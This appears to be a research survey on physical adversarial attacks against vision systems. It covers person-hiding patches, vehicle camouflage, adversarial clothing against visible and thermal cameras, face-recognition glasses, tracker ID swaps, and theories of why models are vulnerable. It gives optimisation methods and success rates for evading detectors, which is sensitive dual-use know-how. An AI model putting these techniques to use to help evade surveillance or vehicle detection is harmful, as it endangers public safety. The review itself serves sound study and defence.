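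Minimising the product probably did worse than minimising objectness alone because the optimisation partly lowered the class score instead of objectness. When objectness is 0.9 and the class score is 0.8, for example, a small cut to the class score reduces the product slightly more than an equal cut to objectness. But Thys and colleagues reported only one result per version, so chance may account for part of the 13-point gap.

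The recall figures also overstate the patch's effect in some ways. Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own boxes as the correct answers, so recall without a patch is exactly 100%, and people the detector missed from the start weren't counted. The same boxes determined where the patch went, so it was usually close to the best position, and most failures occurred where it was off-centre. A person carrying the cardboard has to find that position without help. Thys and colleagues tested the printed patch on video, where it seemed to work well, but gave no count of frames. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

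The basic method is still in use. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on detection, identification and tracking as minimising the sum of two losses. The task loss measures how well the system still works, and the physical loss keeps the pattern printable and smooth. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending driving systems, gives nearly the same formula for attacks that hide objects and uses objectness as its example of the task loss.

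### Camouflage for a whole vehicle

A flat patch on a car door does not hide the car from a camera in front of it, so researchers have moved on to patterns that cover most of the bodywork. As with the 3D-printed turtle, the attacker optimises the texture of a 3D model over many views, using a differentiable renderer, which passes gradients back to the texture. For vehicles, the program pastes each view into a street scene and changes the texture to lower a detector's score.

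Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, identified two faults in this procedure. The first is that a distant car fills few pixels, so most points on its texture receive no gradient and do not change. They fix this by copying the gradient from each point that has one to its nearest neighbours. The second is that the best changes for different views may oppose each other. Suppose the best change to two texture points is (2, 0) for one view and (−1, 1) for another. These partly cancel out in the plain average, (0.5, 0.5). Liang and colleagues instead rank the views by how well the detector still finds the car. They keep the change for the hardest view, where the detector finds the car best, and remove from the other changes any part that lies along the same line. If the first view is the harder one, the second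 change becomes (0, 1) and the average becomes (1, 0.5). This average favours the first view and works slightly against the second, but the second moves up the ranking if the detector starts to find the car there again.

They optimised their camouflage on YOLOv3 and compared it with earlier designs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They measured average precision, which combines recall (the share of objects detected) with the share of detections that are correct, over all confidence thresholds. A lower value means a stronger attack. DETR is a detector built on transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

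| Camouflage (simulated) | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Dual Attention Suppression (2021) | 86.8% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (2022) | 52.6% | 68.0% | 57.0% |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 32.2% | 46.1% | 31.5% |
| RAUCA (2024) | 13.2% | 23.3% | 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues (2025) | 2.2% | 14.6% | 6.3% |

Simulated camouflage has improved a great deal in four years, including against detectors that the attackers did not optimise for. It works least well at street level, where the uncovered tyres make the car easier to detect. YOLOv3's average precision on the camouflaged car was 12.5% with the camera level with the car and zero from 15 degrees upwards. The detector also performs poorly from above without any attack, with an average precision of only 45% on the unpainted car at 60 degrees.

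There is less physical evidence. Liang and colleagues printed the camouflage for 1:24 scale model cars, roughly 20 centimetres long, and did not include a full-size car in this test. The camouflage worked less well than in the simulator, and it was again weakest at low angles.

### Detectors the attacker has never seen

All these patterns were made using a detector whose internals the attacker knew. An attacker who does not know which detector a camera uses can optimise a pattern against several substitute detectors at once and hope that if it fools all of them, it will also fool the unknown one.

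Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They pasted it into photographs and tested it on those two detectors and on SSD, which they had not used in the optimisation. For comparison, they used a plain grey patch and a patch made on YOLOv5 alone with the method of Thys and colleagues. The table gives mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over object types.

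| Patch (digital) | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

On SSD, the new patch beats the grey one by 25 points, 19 of which the 2019 method already achieves. The new method also adjusts the weight of each substitute during the optimisation, but leaving this out changed results by less than half a point. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and photographed them in real scenes. They show examples of missed vehicles and people but give no success rates.

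The choice of substitutes seems to matter more than their number. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, compared detectors by the changes that each would make to a vehicle's texture. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients from two detectors, their similarity is

$$S(a, b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\| \, \|g_b\|}.$$

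A value near 1 means that both detectors require the same change, so the second adds little, while a value near −1 means that they require opposite changes. Liu and colleagues chose four detectors as dissimilar as possible and used a separate procedure to reconcile their gradients on each small part of the texture. Two closely related detectors were much poorer substitutes than two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth detector to the four brought almost no improvement.

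They also attacked the detectors' internal responses. Different networks tend to respond to the same features of an object, so a pattern that weakens those responses may work on a network the attacker has never seen. Their loss has one term for the detector's scores and another that lowers the internal responses to the vehicle and evens out their peaks. Success against unseen convolutional detectors fell from 82% to 69% without the second term and to 42% without the first, so disturbing the shared features was not enough by itself. Dual Attention Suppression, an earlier method that relies on shared features, was also the weakest in the comparison by Liang and colleagues.

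Liu and colleagues then printed the camouflage on film and wrapped it around a 1:18-scale model vehicle. Each trial was one picture, and it counted as a success if the detector's confidence fell below 50%.

| Detectors attacked | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| The four substitutes | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Unseen convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Unseen transformer detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

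The unseen detectors did no better than the substitutes, which is a good result for the attacker. The substitutes may be harder to fool, however, so this does not mean that an attack works better on unknown models. The 50% threshold also favors the attacker, because some of these vehicles would count as detected at the 40% threshold that Thys and colleagues used or the 30% that Chen and colleagues used.

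Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested patches for hiding people against eight detectors, including Faster R-CNN and versions of YOLO from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9. They optimized the patches to lower the "person" scores and push the boxes away from the person. They also added a third term, intended to make the boxes delete one another during non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes. But non-maximum suppression always keeps the highest-scoring box, so this cannot hide anybody by itself. The third term probably helps because it also rewards lower scores.

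When Yan and colleagues pasted patches into photographs, average precision fell below 45% for every pairing of the detector used to optimise the patch and the detector attacked. When both were the same detector, average precision fell to 0.9% on YOLOv2, 7% on YOLOv9 and 28% on Faster R-CNN. Like Thys and colleagues, they treated the detector's output on unpatched photographs as the correct answer. They did not test a plain patch, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from covering the body. In the physical test, they placed a printed patch 24 centimetres wide at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera and ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They report high success rates, but few surveillance cameras film people from so close.

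Transfer may also improve if the attacker makes the patch against a detector already trained to resist patches. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), the researchers made a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector to resist it, made a new patch against the hardened detector and repeated the cycle. The later patches worked better on other detectors than the early ones.

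### Searching with scores alone

An attacker who can submit pictures to the detector and read its scores doesn't need a substitute. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, estimate the gradient by trial and error. Their program tries many random variations of a patch and records how far each one lowers the score of the picture's most confident label. It then moves the patch $\theta$ towards the variations that worked:

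$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i \, \epsilon_i.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the $i$-th of $M$ random variations, $r_i$ is its success relative to the others, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If variations with a brighter top corner tend to lower the score, the update brightens that corner. The program also learns from earlier attempts where to put the patch, and it enlarges the patch when progress stalls.

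An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the original label fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or less. Attacks succeeded on 77.5% of pictures for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The typical patch for YOLOv5 covered about 8% of the picture. Choosing the patch's position carefully made little difference, since the attack succeeded on 78.9% of pictures for YOLOv5 without that step.

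Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The median number of queries per picture for YOLOv5 is 1,079 in the main results but 49 in another passage. The reported drop in confidence for Faster R-CNN is only 0.075, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of nearly 90% when success requires a drop of 0.25.

The test also counts a mislabelled object as a success. In one example, the detector recognised a boat with 91% confidence, then with the patch labelled it a cat with 92%, so the object had not disappeared. Each patch works on only one picture. An earlier method produced a reusable patch from scores alone, but it needed about 110,000 queries. Both methods need the detector's scores, which an attacker would not get from a camera that reports only whether an alarm has sounded. The success rates all come from patches pasted into digital images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also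 printed some patches in a small pilot, and one made YOLO label a bicycle as a motorbike.

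## What changes when the pattern is worn, the camera sees heat, or people are tracked?

Stiff cardboard keeps a pattern flat, but clothing folds and stretches as the wearer moves. To measure the effect, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, made a patch with the method of Thys and colleagues, printed it on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of the video frames.

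### Modelling the folds

Rotating or shrinking a pattern in simulation changes all of it in the same way, whereas a fold bends one part and leaves the rest alone. Xu and colleagues therefore added thin-plate splines, which bend a flat picture smoothly so that chosen points land in given places. To learn how a real shirt bends, they printed a checkerboard on one, filmed a person moving in it and located the corners of the squares in each frame. Comparing two frames shows how far each corner moved, and the spline fills in the movement of the points between them. For a point with coordinates $(\phi, \psi)$, the shift in one direction is

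$$\Delta(\phi, \psi) = a_0 + a_1 \phi + a_2 \psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \, U(r_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r,$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th corner. The terms with $a$ shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern. The sum adds local bending, and if every $c_i$ is zero, there is none. The optimisation then applies these recorded deformations to the pattern at random, just as EOT applies random rotations.

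The table gives the share of video frames in which each T-shirt worked, averaged over indoor, outdoor and unfamiliar scenes.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 18% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without splines | 37% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with splines | 57% | 47% |

VentureBeat reported success rates against YOLOv2 of 63% in physical tests and 79% in simulation, based on an early version of the paper. The July 2020 version gives 57% and 74%.

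The test favoured the shirt in one respect, because the detectors ignored anything below 70% confidence, while Thys and colleagues had used a 40% threshold. Even so, YOLOv2 found the wearer in more than four frames out of ten. The shirt's success rate dropped sharply when the wearer turned 30 degrees away from the camera, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, which hid part of the shirt, the success rate was 32%.

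Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, printed patterns on sweatshirts and found, by contrast, that adding splines to the optimisation made the patterns worse. Their best sweatshirts worked about half the time against YOLOv2 but did not transfer well to other detectors. This figure is not directly comparable with the 57%, because it comes from photographs of one person at ten locations, not from video of people walking.

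Wu and colleagues thought that the splines made the optimisation too difficult. The kind of spline may also matter, since Wu's group simulated random crumpling, while Xu and colleagues used deformations recorded from a real shirt. That would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that, for distance, accurate simulation helped and stronger random variation did harm. Neither Wu's group nor Xu's compared the two kinds of spline directly.

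Folds are only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues put paper patches on printed photographs of people, and although these "paper dolls" were flat, they fooled the detector less often than the digital versions did. The researchers attributed most of this drop to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression.

### Textures that work from any side

A patch on the chest works only while the chest faces the camera. Covering the garment with copies of the patch does not solve this, because the camera often sees the right half of one copy next to the left half of another, a combination the patch was not optimised for. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured the effect in digital pictures. The intact patch by Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 35%, but with pieces cut at random from a sheet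 of repeated copies, it was 83%.

Their solution was to optimise a tile as if its opposite edges were joined. Suppose a tile has four columns, A, B, C and D. On the finished cloth it repeats as ABCDABCD, so a window two columns wide may show AB, BC, CD or DA. Random crops from a single tile never include DA. If the right edge continues into the left, and the bottom into the top, the crops cover every combination the cloth can show. This method lowered average precision on random pieces to 66%. Adding a neural network that generates the texture lowered it to 36%, almost as far as the intact patch had.

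Hu and colleagues then had a tailor make clothes from the printed cloth. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, which gave 192 frames per garment. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89% of frames for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for a texture of random colours. These figures are averages over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The clothes worked almost perfectly from the front and back but less well from the side, where the camera sees less cloth.

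Most of these textures are garish, so later designs imitate military camouflage. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) reports that such clothes had a success rate of 86% against Faster R-CNN. The rate was 19% when the optimisation did not simulate how the cloth deforms, and zero for random camouflage. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that modelling cloth is worth the effort.

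*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage out of small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. In its simulated comparison against YOLOv5, success depended heavily on how much of the clothing was covered. The patch by Thys and colleagues hid the person in 12.6% of pictures, no more than random camouflage did (12.8%), but in 62.1% when it was repeated over all the clothing. The new camouflage reached 97.5%, only slightly more than the 96.9% for the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues repeated in the same way, so its main advantage is that it looks ordinary.

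A pattern can have a high success rate even when the detector still reports people. AdvReal, another pattern in the comparison, reached 97.2% when repeated over the clothing, but the detector drew many false "person" boxes, which could still set off an alarm. Only 8.4% of the boxes it drew were correct.

In physical tests, Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In simulation, the attack's success rate fell with distance, from 96% at 3 metres to 61% at 9 metres.

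### Glasses against face recognition

A person detector only has to detect that someone is present, while face recognition has to identify them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe the usual method, in which a network turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and the system compares this list with those of known faces. One common measure is cosine similarity, which Liu and colleagues used to compare gradients. A value closer to 1 means that the network represents the two faces more similarly.

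Dodging means avoiding recognition, for example by a watchlist system, and the attacker does it by lowering the similarity to their own stored picture. Impersonation means raising the similarity to one particular other person, for example to unlock that person's phone. Suppose the system accepts a match at a similarity of 0.5 or higher, and the attacker normally scores 0.8 against their own picture and 0.1 against a colleague's. A pattern that changes these scores to 0.4 and 0.3 is enough for dodging but not for impersonating the colleague. Impersonation is usually harder because the system has to match the attacker to one specific person.

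Sharif and colleagues' spectacle frames of 2016 could serve either purpose. A mask $M$, equal to 1 on the frames and 0 elsewhere, limits the change to the frames:

$$x' = (1 - M) \cdot x + M \cdot p.$$

Here $x$ is the picture of the face and $p$ is the printed pattern. In the physical test described in Eye on AI's *Is That Guacamole Actually My Mother?*, the researchers printed the frames, cut them out, attached them to real glasses and photographed themselves wearing them. Dodging worked in nearly all cases, though one researcher who normally wore glasses needed larger frames. Impersonation worked for some pairs of people. According to Boing Boing (2016), the system identified a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich at a rate of 87.87%.

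These results came mainly from white-box attacks, although Sharif and colleagues also showed how similar techniques could work without access to the model. Each pair of eyeglass frames was made for a particular wearer, unlike a patch that anybody can carry.

### Cameras that see heat

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which a surface emits even in complete darkness. The power it emits per unit of area is

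$$M = \varepsilon \sigma T^4,$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant, and the emissivity ε measures how readily the material radiates. Two inks on the same shirt have nearly the same temperature and usually similar emissivity, so a printed pattern all but disappears. To draw a pattern that the camera can see, the attacker has to change $T$ or ε from place to place. Cooling a surface from 30 °C to 25 °C, for example, reduces its radiation by about 6%.

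The first attack on thermal person detectors used a board of small light bulbs in optimised positions. It reduced the detector's performance by 34.48%, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), but the attack worked only when the board roughly faced the camera.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, replaced the bulbs with pieces of aerogel, a light insulating material, on a shirt. Insulated squares appear cool to the camera and the others appear warm, so the pattern looks like a QR code. The choice to insulate a square or not has no gradient, so the optimiser works with the probability that each square is insulated. It adds random noise and pushes the result towards 0 or 1, rounding the values only for the finished pattern. A penalty on the number of insulated squares saves material and keeps the shirt breathable.

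In physical tests, the shirt lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random arrangement of squares and 22.8% for a fully insulated shirt. The arrangement of warm and cool areas therefore mattered much more than the amount of heat the shirt blocked.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes a later design, based on 3D models, that hid the wearer from YOLOv9 in 80% of thermal photographs indoors and 77% outdoors. Its effectiveness dropped quickly beyond 8 metres.

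### One garment for two sensors

Some systems combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one, and a garment that fools only one of them may not be enough. An earlier design laid transparent heat-reflecting film over a printed pattern, but the film blocked 30% of the light and dulled the colours. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, avoid the overlap. Each small square of the garment is either printed fabric or aluminium film, which has a low emissivity and looks cold. Square $i$ therefore shows the two cameras

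$$X_i = p_i \,[\text{chosen colour}, \text{body heat}] + (1 - p_i)\,[\text{colour of film}, \text{heat of film}],$$

where $p_i$ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. If the optimiser chooses film, it loses control of the colour there. Improving the two patterns separately could produce a garment that nobody can make.

The method alternates at random between colour and material. At each step, it improves the colours of about 70% of the squares while keeping their materials fixed. For the rest, it keeps the colours fixed and adjusts the choice of material. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 46–88%, depending on the detector, to at least 98.8%.

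In the physical test, five volunteers walked indoors and outdoors at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The researchers extracted 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal pictures from 116 videos. Some detectors combine the two pictures before analysing them, some partway through the analysis, and others after producing boxes for each picture. YOLOv11 analysed the two pictures separately.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Adversarial clothes |
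|---|---|---|
| Combines pictures early | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Combines features partway through | 19.6% | 76.5% |
| Combines results late | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible picture | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal picture | 11.6% | 64.4% |

These are the shares of people the detector missed. The two YOLOv11 rows do not show how often both cameras missed the same person at the same time. If both rows cover the same pairs of pictures, that rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 61%. An alarm that sounds when either camera detects someone would miss people at that rate.

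Zhu and colleagues also found that a garment made for one kind of detector may fail on another. In simulation, clothes optimised against the early-combining detector hid the wearer from YOLOv11 in only 1% of cases. Optimising against all four kinds at once raised this to 96%, and the same garment hid the wearer in 76% to 99% of cases from four detectors not used in the optimisation.

### A shirt that switches on

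Adversarial clothes usually show their pattern all the time, to people as well as cameras. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, made a shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on its heating pads. The heat turns a layer of black dye transparent, revealing a coloured pattern within 50 seconds. The pads also form a warm shape that disrupts thermal detection. The dye clears at about 30 °C, so hot weather could reveal the pattern when the wearer doesn't want it to show.

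The optimisation first searches for a shape that hides people in thermal pictures, then keeps that shape fixed and uses EOT to find colours that hide them in visible pictures. In digital tests with four detectors, the patterns hid 80% to 89% of the people in one set of thermal pictures, but only 38% to 54% in one set of visible pictures.

Long and colleagues made the ten best patterns into T-shirts and filmed them in a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street, with people in ordinary clothes nearby for comparison. They report that the shirts worked up to 30 metres away and at angles of up to 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the visible pattern was too small and blurred to work, but the thermal one still did. The abstract gives a success rate above 80% across real environments, but the main text supports this only with example pictures, not counts. The digital results in visible light were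 also much lower, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often the shirt would hide its wearer from both cameras.

### Why X-ray scanners need a different pattern

Ink is even less use against the software that looks for forbidden items in X-ray pictures of luggage. These pictures record how much of the beam passes through the bag:

$$I = I_0 \, e^{-(\mu_1 d_1 + \mu_2 d_2 + \dots)}.$$

Here $I_0$ is the strength of the beam before it enters the bag, $d_k$ is the thickness of the $k$-th object in its path, and $\mu_k$ measures how strongly that object's material absorbs X-rays. A layer of ink is so thin that it barely changes the sum, so an attacker would have to optimise the shape, thickness and position of a solid object instead of its colours.

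The contributions add up along the beam, so the object could lie above or below the item and still change the item's image. If the item alone lets through 37% of the beam ($\mu d = 1$), adding an object with $\mu d = 0.5$ reduces this to 22%. A thick metal plate could block the view, but it would leave a conspicuous dark area for a human screener to check.

### From single frames to tracks

The detectors discussed so far treat each frame as a new picture. Surveillance systems often add a tracker, which gives each person a number and tries to keep it the same as they move. A common design repeats four steps:

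1. It predicts where each tracked person should be in the new frame, based on their recent movement.
2. The detector draws boxes around the people it finds.
3. The tracker compares the boxes with the predictions, mainly by how much they overlap and sometimes also by appearance, and chooses the best overall matching.
4. It updates the matched tracks, keeps unmatched ones for a limited time and considers starting new tracks for any boxes left over.

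One missed frame may not matter, because a tracker keeps a lost track for a limited time. For example, it might keep one for 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds at 25 frames per second. If a T-shirt hides its wearer for 20 frames and then fails, the person may keep the same track number. After 40 missed frames, the system detects the person again but assigns a new number, so it no longer connects them to where they were before.

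Tracking can also help the attacker. Many trackers start a new track only after several detections in a row, to avoid following false alarms. If the detector finds the wearer only in isolated frames, the tracker may never start a track. Two patterns that each hide people in 57% of frames can therefore have quite different effects, depending on how those frames are spread over time.

Another kind of attack leaves people visible but makes the tracker confuse them with each other. Suppose two people pass close together, and each person's box overlaps their own predicted position by 0.6 and the other's by 0.4. The correct matching then has a total overlap of 1.2, and the swapped one has 0.8. If an attack shifts the boxes until these overlaps become 0.45 and 0.55, the totals become 0.9 and 1.1, and the tracker swaps the two people's ID numbers. It then predicts each person's next position from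 the wrong track, so the mistake can last after the attack has ended. Because the number of people on the screen stays the same, an operator who watches only for missing people would not notice the swap.

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that tests should measure whether each person keeps the correct identity, as well as whether the detection box disappears. They cite two attacks, Tracklet-Switch and F&F Attack, as evidence that confused identities are a separate risk, but give no success rates for either. The T-shirt and sweatshirt tests scored individual frames and photographs, so they do not show whether a tracker would have lost the wearer.

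## Why do vision models have this weakness, and have newer models lost it?

Classifiers, detectors and face recognition systems all have this weakness, so researchers have looked for a shared cause. The near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues described explains why many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. It doesn't explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see, or why a pattern computed for one network often fools another.

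### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns carry real information. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people would notice it. A feature $f(x)$ is some measurement of the picture, such as how furry it looks. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ within the budget $\Delta$:

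$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y \, f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \, f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 in every picture of a cat and −0.1 in every picture of a dog. A classifier that relies on this texture identifies every animal correctly. But an attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.2 can make every cat measure −0.1 and every dog +0.1, so the classifier gets every picture wrong. The same attack would fail if the classifier relied on an ear shape that measured +1 for cats and −1 for dogs.

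To test whether such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary classifier and its training set. They picked a wrong label for each picture, changed the picture slightly until the classifier gave that label, and then relabelled the picture to match. A person would see dogs labelled "cat" in the new set. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label.

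| Training set | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a classifier that had learned the visible shapes from that set would label every dog a cat. The correct answers must have come from the faint changes.

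*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the alterations had also introduced traces of visible features. A simple model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set, so these traces explain part of that result. After training on the fixed-label set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so the test does not undermine that result.

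The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

But some adversarial examples carry no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures to make one network give the wrong label while ten similar networks still gave the right one. These pictures fooled the first network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. Pictures from a standard attack fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained on Nakkiran's pictures with the wrong labels got only 2.5% of normal pictures right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on pictures from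 the standard attack.

Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to learn. The network had to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, and a tenth of its training labels were wrong. With pixel values ranging from −1 to 1, a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised almost all the wrong labels could be fooled by changes of 0.01. Stopping the training early produced a robust network, so the weakness in this task came from overfitting.

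Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful patterns were the only cause. The two results are compatible, but the difference between them matters for security because an attacker without access to the model depends on examples that transfer, and Nakkiran's hardly transfer at all.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later questioned how useful the patterns are. It trained networks in several ways on pictures containing only robust features or only non-robust ones, and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on natural pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained on the non-robust set reached 64.5% of the accuracy of those trained on natural pictures when they learned from labels in the ordinary way, but only 14.1% when they learned by restoring noisy pictures and 7.4% when they learned by matching different versions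 of the same picture. The robust set gave between 77.5% and 88.0% under the same three methods. The faint patterns therefore seem to be shortcuts that suit training with labels, so the weakness seems to come from the training method as well as the pictures.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites evidence that pictures made to fool neural networks also mislead people who see them only briefly. People resist such pictures when they have normal viewing time, and the review suggests that whatever protects them could inspire defences for neural networks.

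### Features that share the same space

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. A network usually represents more features than it has internal dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so some features have to overlap. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ and a strength $a_i$. Reading feature $j$ from the network's internal state $h$ gives

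$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it vanishes only if all those features are at right angles to $v_j$. Suppose "person" has a strength of 0.6 and overlaps by −0.2 with each of five unrelated features. A pattern that raises all five to 0.3 lowers the reading for "person" by 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3, which halves it without changing the evidence that a person is there. The overlap normally does little harm because ordinary pictures rarely activate all five at once.

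Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When classes had to share dimensions, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time if the networks had arranged their features independently, and 98% of the time if the training data had forced both into nearly the same arrangement. In image classifiers that represented ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Overlap is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it explains much less about an attack's effects in networks with more dimensions.

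Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, seems to reduce the overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports roughly twice as much interference in ordinary models as in robust ones. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, linked this to the earlier account. Adversarial training made a toy network drop exactly the 70 of its 100 features that were designed to be non-robust. The setup partly guaranteed this result, because the attack's budget was several times larger than any value those features could take.

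### A patch that touches nothing

Fast detectors process the whole picture in one pass, so a box's score can depend on pixels far outside it. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, put a digital patch covering less than 6% of each picture in its top left corner. They used only pictures in which the patch touched no object of the type under attack.

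A patch placed in the corner of a picture and optimised for that picture lowered YOLOv2's mean average precision from 76.0% to 55.4%. A white square or random noise in the same corner had no effect. Reusing one patch for all pictures of an object type worked about as well, lowering precision from 76.9% to 56.2%. The effect varied widely between types, with precision falling from 79% to 30% for aeroplanes but only from 75% to 65% for people. This may be because aeroplanes have more predictable surroundings.

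Saha and colleagues then altered YOLOv2 so that its later layers could not combine neighbouring parts of the picture. The reusable patches stopped working completely, which is good evidence that they had relied on context. However, precision on clean pictures fell to 59.6%, barely above the normal detector's precision under attack. A less restrictive method, which penalised the detector during training for relying on anything outside its boxes, kept clean precision at 76.1% and raised precision under attack to 64.8%.

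Context can also help the defender. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes an attack detector that looks for inconsistencies between nearby regions and between objects. It works better when an attack makes a false object appear on top of a real one, because the two then conflict more.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

If models get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, a model that learns to ignore them should be less accurate on normal pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 adversarially trained classifiers published up to 2024. Where a normally trained model with the same architecture was available for comparison, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. The difference was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. Only two robust models were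 more accurate than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points, and one of those counterparts had only a similar architecture.

These figures show how much accuracy has been lost to robustness so far, but not that the loss is unavoidable. Theoretical results are mixed. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple problem in which robust training rules out the most accurate classifier. They then gave a closely related problem in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and robust training finds it while standard training does not. The two goals also do not conflict in Nakkiran's black and white pictures. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) summarises similarly divided research, in which one group proves from the geometry of the data that the goals conflict and another disputes this.

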